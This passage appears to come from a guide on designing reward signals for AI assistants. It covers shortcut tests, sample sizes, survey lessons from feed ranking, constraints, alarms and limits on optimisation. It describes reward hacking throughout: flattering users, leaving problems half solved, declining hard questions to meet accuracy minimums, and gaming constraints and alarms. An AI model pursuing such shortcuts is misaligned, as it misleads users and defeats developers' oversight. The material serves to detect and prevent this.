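Once a signal has passed the legal check, the developer should list the ways a model could raise it without helping anyone, and build a test for each before training. Tests built after training tend to cover only the shortcuts that someone has already noticed.

| Reward | Cheap way to raise it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Praise whatever the user proposes | Present the same plan as the user's own and as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts |
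| Number of messages | Leave problems half solved | Count the messages a simulated user needs to fix a fault with a known solution |
| Return visits | End by hinting at something more | Say goodbye in scripted chats and read the replies |
| Accepted code | Attempt only easy edits | Set a fixed list of tasks and count every skipped task as a failure |
| Reading time | Use harder words and longer sentences | Give readers a fixed time, then quiz them on the answer |
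| Decoded satisfaction | Produce whatever the decoder mistakes for satisfaction | Show the highest-scoring answers to new people and ask which they prefer |

The test for flattery doesn't require anyone to judge which plans are good. Suppose the assistant advises against 60 of 100 plans when they are described as a stranger's, and against 35 when the same plans are described as the user's. The 25-point gap can only come from whose plans the assistant thinks they are.

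A developer can also measure how much each shortcut would raise the reward before training the assistant. For example, the developer can take 500 ordinary answers and make two edited copies of each, one with an added compliment and one with a factual error corrected. If the reward model raises its score by an average of 0.3 for the compliment and 0.1 for the correction, training will push the assistant strongly toward compliments, which are also easier to produce. Gupta and Joshi's experiments showed that the damage also depends on how often the model already uses a shortcut, so the developer should count how many ordinary answers contain a compliment.

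To find shortcuts that nobody thought of, the developer can train a small throwaway model against the signal much harder than it would train any real version, then read what the model writes. If the model ends up producing only "Thought Process:", the developer has found a flaw in the signal using little compute. However, a small model may miss shortcuts that a more capable one would find.

These tests lose their value if the developer trains on them. An assistant could learn to give the same verdict whenever someone presents a plan twice, while still flattering users who ask about their poems. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training and rewrite them regularly.

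### Training at several strengths

The next step is to train several versions that differ only in the weight on the signal, including one with no weight on it. The developer randomly assigns users to the versions. A month later, it asks a random sample from each group whether the help they received turned out well, and keeps their answers out of training. The results might look like this:

| Weight on thumbs | Thumbs-up per 1,000 answers | Satisfied a month later |
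|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70.0% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 71.8% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 71.5% |
| 0.4 | 14 | 67.9% |

With 8,200 replies for each version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 1.4 points. The rise from 70.0% to 71.8% and the fall to 67.9% are probably both real, but the difference between 71.8% and 71.5% could easily be chance. A developer should choose the weight of 0.1, because doubling it brings more thumbs-up but no measurable benefit. A developer who looked only at thumbs-up would have picked the worst version, which scored 67.9%.

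Each strength needs more than one training run, because some runs may collapse while others with the same reward turn out well.

Expert review is quicker than waiting a month, and it can catch errors that users never notice. A tenancy lawyer can see that a letter cites the wrong law even if the tenant is happy with it. The reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote which answer. Because they don't know the user's circumstances, they are better at judging whether advice is accurate than whether it suited the person.

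A held-out measure can become a target even if no model trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions and releases the one with the highest satisfaction score. If all 20 were equally good, the winner would still look nearly one point better than it was, by luck. Over many releases, this process also favours any version whose behaviour pleases survey respondents. The remedy is to keep another measure that the developer checks only when deciding on a release, and to collect fresh survey replies for the chosen version.

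Missing replies can hide a fall in satisfaction too. If a developer surveys 1,000 users and 560 of the 800 who reply (70%) say they are satisfied, the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 56%, if none of the other 200 are satisfied, to 76%, if all of them are. This range is far wider than the two-point difference the developer is looking for. A version that drives unhappy users away will also lose their replies, so the developer has to contact people who have stopped using the assistant and compare response rates between versions.

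### How many users a test needs

The number of users needed in each group, or arm, is roughly

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where p is the usual share of satisfied users and d is the gap the developer wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a fall from 70% to 68%, p is 0.7 and d is 0.02, so

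n = 2 × 0.21 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 8,200

A slightly more exact formula, which allows for the greater variation at 68%, gives about 8,400. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a one-point fall takes four times as many users, or about 33,000 in each arm. If only one user in ten answers the survey, the developer has to ask ten times as many people.

Small studies can reliably detect only very large differences. With 20 people in each arm, each giving one judgement, the same formula gives a smallest detectable gap of about 40 points, such as a fall from 70% to 30%. A result of "no significant difference" from such a study is almost no evidence that an assistant is safe to release. It is better to decide in advance on the largest acceptable fall, say two points, and release the new version only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

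Repeated judgements help, but less than the same number of judgements from different people. If each person gives k judgements, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the number of people needed is multiplied by

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k

With ten judgements per person and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 0.28. A test with 20 people per arm could then detect a gap of about 21 points instead of 40. Even with unlimited judgements per person, the smallest detectable gap would be about 18 points, because the 20 people in an arm may be unusual.

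Having every person judge both versions removes much of that difficulty. If each person is equally generous or strict with both versions, those differences between people cancel out. Twenty people who each judge ten answers from each version could detect a gap of about 11 points. This works for measuring the quality of single answers but not dependency or loneliness, because a month with one version can change how someone reacts to the next.

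Expert comparisons need fewer judgements because each one compares two answers directly. It takes about 200 independent comparisons to detect that experts prefer the new answer 60% of the time rather than 50%, and about 800 to detect a 55% preference.

An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose satisfaction falls from 70% to 50% among a tenth of users and stays the same for everyone else. Overall satisfaction falls by only two points, and detecting that takes 8,200 users per arm. If the developer suspects which users are affected and samples them separately, fewer than 100 per arm are enough. The tests for shortcuts can suggest which groups to sample.

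### What feed-ranking teams learned from surveys

Social media companies have years of experience combining engagement with other signals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. It supports the workshop's conclusions with public evidence where available, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

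Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about single items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Unlike thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, these surveys go to a random sample, so the most eager users don't dominate the results. Too few people see the surveys for the platforms to rank every post from the answers alone, so they train a model to predict how each user would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

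That is weak for any single post. If the scores follow bell curves, the 10% of posts with the highest predictions would average only about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in actual answers. But even a weak prediction can be useful across millions of posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms also told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

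Survey results depend heavily on wording. For example, people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also give mostly fours and fives on five-point scales, since few posts are so bad that they aren't worth anyone's time. YouTube dealt with this by offering one negative option and four positive ones, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". An assistant that asks "Was this helpful?" sets an equally low bar, and it could set a higher one by asking "Would you want this answer again, knowing how things turned out?"

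Developers can also fool themselves or others by how they word a question. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. A developer could do the same by accident if it tried ten questions and reported the one on which the new version did best. Committing to one question before seeing any results prevents this.

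Even large changes to ranking typically moved broad measures, such as wellbeing and political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the same reasoning, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each arm, and smaller effects take more. Answers to narrower questions about what people saw or experienced were easier to change. A developer testing an assistant should therefore ask users whether the letter worked or whether they regretted sending the message, and use general wellbeing as a check for large harms.

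Short and long trials of the same change can give opposite results. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for low quality. After a month these users were more active by most measures, viewing around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube pushed down "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. Platforms usually run launch experiments for one or two weeks, which would probably have favoured the lower-quality version in both cases. A developer can guard against this by leaving a small group of users on the old version for six months or longer.

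Platforms also learn from controls such as "see less like this". At most a few percent of users use them, but those who do tend to flag low-quality content. Facebook trained a model on this negative feedback and used it in ranking, which raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. Some people abuse the controls by reporting opponents to bury their posts. Platforms respond by limiting how much any one user's reports count, or by giving users trust scores. A developer who trains an assistant on complaints needs similar limits, since a coordinated group could use complaints to make the assistant avoid a topic.

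This evidence is useful but uneven, because the platforms kept much of their data private. An assistant could also exploit a weak survey model much further than a feed could, because a feed only ranks existing posts.

### Weighted sums and constraints

Feeds typically combine their predictions in a weighted sum, and developers often combine rewards for an assistant in the same way. The danger is that a large gain on one reward can pay for a loss on another. Consider three answers to a question about a tenancy dispute:

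| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Sum (0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × approval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.785 |
| Friendly | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.824 |
| Flattering | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.860 |

The sum favours the flattering answer because its high approval score outweighs its errors. Weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval would favour the friendly answer, by 0.856 to 0.840. But reward models often have no maximum score. If the model learns a form of flattery that scores 1.3 for approval, the flattering answer's sum rises to 0.90, and it wins even with these weights.

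With a constraint, the developer instead requires an accuracy of at least 0.90 and rewards approval only among the answers that meet it. The friendly answer wins, and the flattering one fails on accuracy however high its approval. Han's team suggested this kind of constraint for Meta's hearts.

In training, a developer can enforce a constraint with a weight that adjusts itself. The reward is

approval + λ × (accuracy − 0.90)

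where λ is the current price of inaccuracy. Whenever average accuracy drops below 0.90, the program raises λ, and when accuracy is comfortably above 0.90, it lowers λ. In the example, the flattering answer wins until λ reaches 3.3, after which the friendly answer wins. If the flattery becomes more effective and its approval rises to 1.3, the price has to rise to 5.8, and the program will keep raising it for as long as accuracy is too low. At any moment this is still a weighted sum, but the model can't profit for long from finding a better way to please users.

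A model can game constraints too. If a constraint applies only to average accuracy, an assistant could score 0.95 on 90% of its answers and 0.45 on the other 10%, and still average 0.90. The 10% could be the emotional conversations where flattery raises the reward most. The developer should set a separate minimum for each type of request and each group of users that the tests have shown to be at risk.

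The accuracy score is itself a proxy, and an assistant might meet the minimum by declining difficult questions or by being vague, since an answer that claims nothing contains no errors. Adding a minimum for usefulness would reject the emptiest answers, but each new requirement gives the model another measure to exploit. If the accuracy minimum were set too high, such as at 0.94, only the plain answer would pass, although most users might prefer a slightly less precise one that they can follow.

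Sometimes the best weight for a signal is zero. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts. Similarly, an assistant's developer could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training on recipes but ignore them for medical questions and relationship advice. This relies on sorting conversations correctly, and some belong in both groups, such as when a user asks for a recipe that will win back her ex-husband.

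### Filters, alarms and evaluation

A filter removes unwanted answers before they reach users or before the next round of training. Because it gives no reward, the model has no direct incentive to score highly on it. But answers it misses can still earn reward from other signals, as with the travel assistant in the simulations by Williams's team. Developers who use filters should regularly read a random sample of what gets through, since the rejected examples show only the tricks the filter recognises.

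An alarm flags conversations for a person to review, without changing the model's answers. It suits signals that are too unreliable to train on. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and an alarm catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 800 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its warnings are right. That is far too inaccurate for a reward, but it is valuable for an alarm, because someone who reads 500 flagged conversations will find about 37 harmful ones, while reading 500 at random would probably turn up one or none.

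An alarm loses its value if developers respond to it only by adjusting the training until it stops and then releasing the model. After ten rounds of this, they have selected a model that doesn't trigger the alarm but may still do harm. A better response is to read the flagged conversations, fix the reward that caused them, and check the result with a different measure.

The most cautious role for a signal is evaluation only, where the developer uses it to compare finished versions of the model and never to score individual answers. This role is best for retention and for most brain and body signals, because it gives the model far fewer chances to learn their quirks. It also needs fewer recordings, so paying volunteers is practical. But a signal that decides every release for two years is in effect a slow reward, and the developer should treat it as one.

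### Limiting how far training goes

The simplest protection against overoptimisation is to stop early or to limit how far the model can diverge from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues' 2026 formula gives a rough estimate of how much divergence a data set can support. In their simplified setting, divergence beyond log(1 + 2pM) doesn't raise the possible gain, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share relevant to a given request. With 30,000 comparisons, of which one in 1,000 is relevant, the limit is log(61), or about 4.1. Choosing the best of 165 answers produces about the same divergence. Ten times as much data would raise the limit only to 6.4. The formula assumes that the comparisons measure what the developer cares about, so it doesn't account for flattery that the annotators themselves liked.

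Limiting the strength of training also can't repair a signal that points the wrong way. In the earlier worked example, where quality was hard to improve and a pleasing manner was easy, full training raised the signal to 2.24 and left users with a benefit of −0.27. Suppose the developer stops rewarding increases in the signal above 1, and the model reaches 1 with as little change as possible. Quality then rises by 0.2 and pleasing manner by 1.6, so the benefit is 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.6, or −0.12, which is a smaller loss than under full training but still a loss. If the developer instead limits pleasing manner to 1 and trains at full strength, quality rises to 0.97 and the benefit to +0.77.

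That requires a measure of manner, and the model can exploit that measure too. A detector that counts compliments would miss an assistant that pleases people by never disagreeing. The developer would have to repeat the price test on the trained model to look for whatever has replaced the compliments.

Several reward models are harder to game than one, provided they have different weaknesses. Suppose three models score an honest answer 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and score a string of nonsense 2.00, 0.30 and 0.40. Averaging the scores ranks the nonsense higher, by 0.90 to 0.75, while taking the lowest score ranks the honest answer higher, by 0.70 to 0.30. But if all three models learned from users who enjoy flattery, all three will score flattery highly, and taking the lowest score won't help. Taking the lowest score may also penalise good but unusual answers that one model scores too low.

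Another protection is to make shortcuts less reliable. Gupta and Joshi found that a model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which suggests switching between judges during training so that a trick that fools one of them often fails. Their experiment was small and used simple arithmetic, and a model that keeps trying might still find a trick that fools every judge.

Fresh judgements are the most direct remedy, because they cover the answers the assistant now gives. After each round of training, people judge a sample of new answers, including the highest-scoring ones, and the developer retrains the reward model before continuing. Cursor's short release cycle works similarly. But each round also teaches the assistant what the latest judges like. Since the assistant may already have changed its users' standards, some judges should be people who have used a different version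 or none at all.
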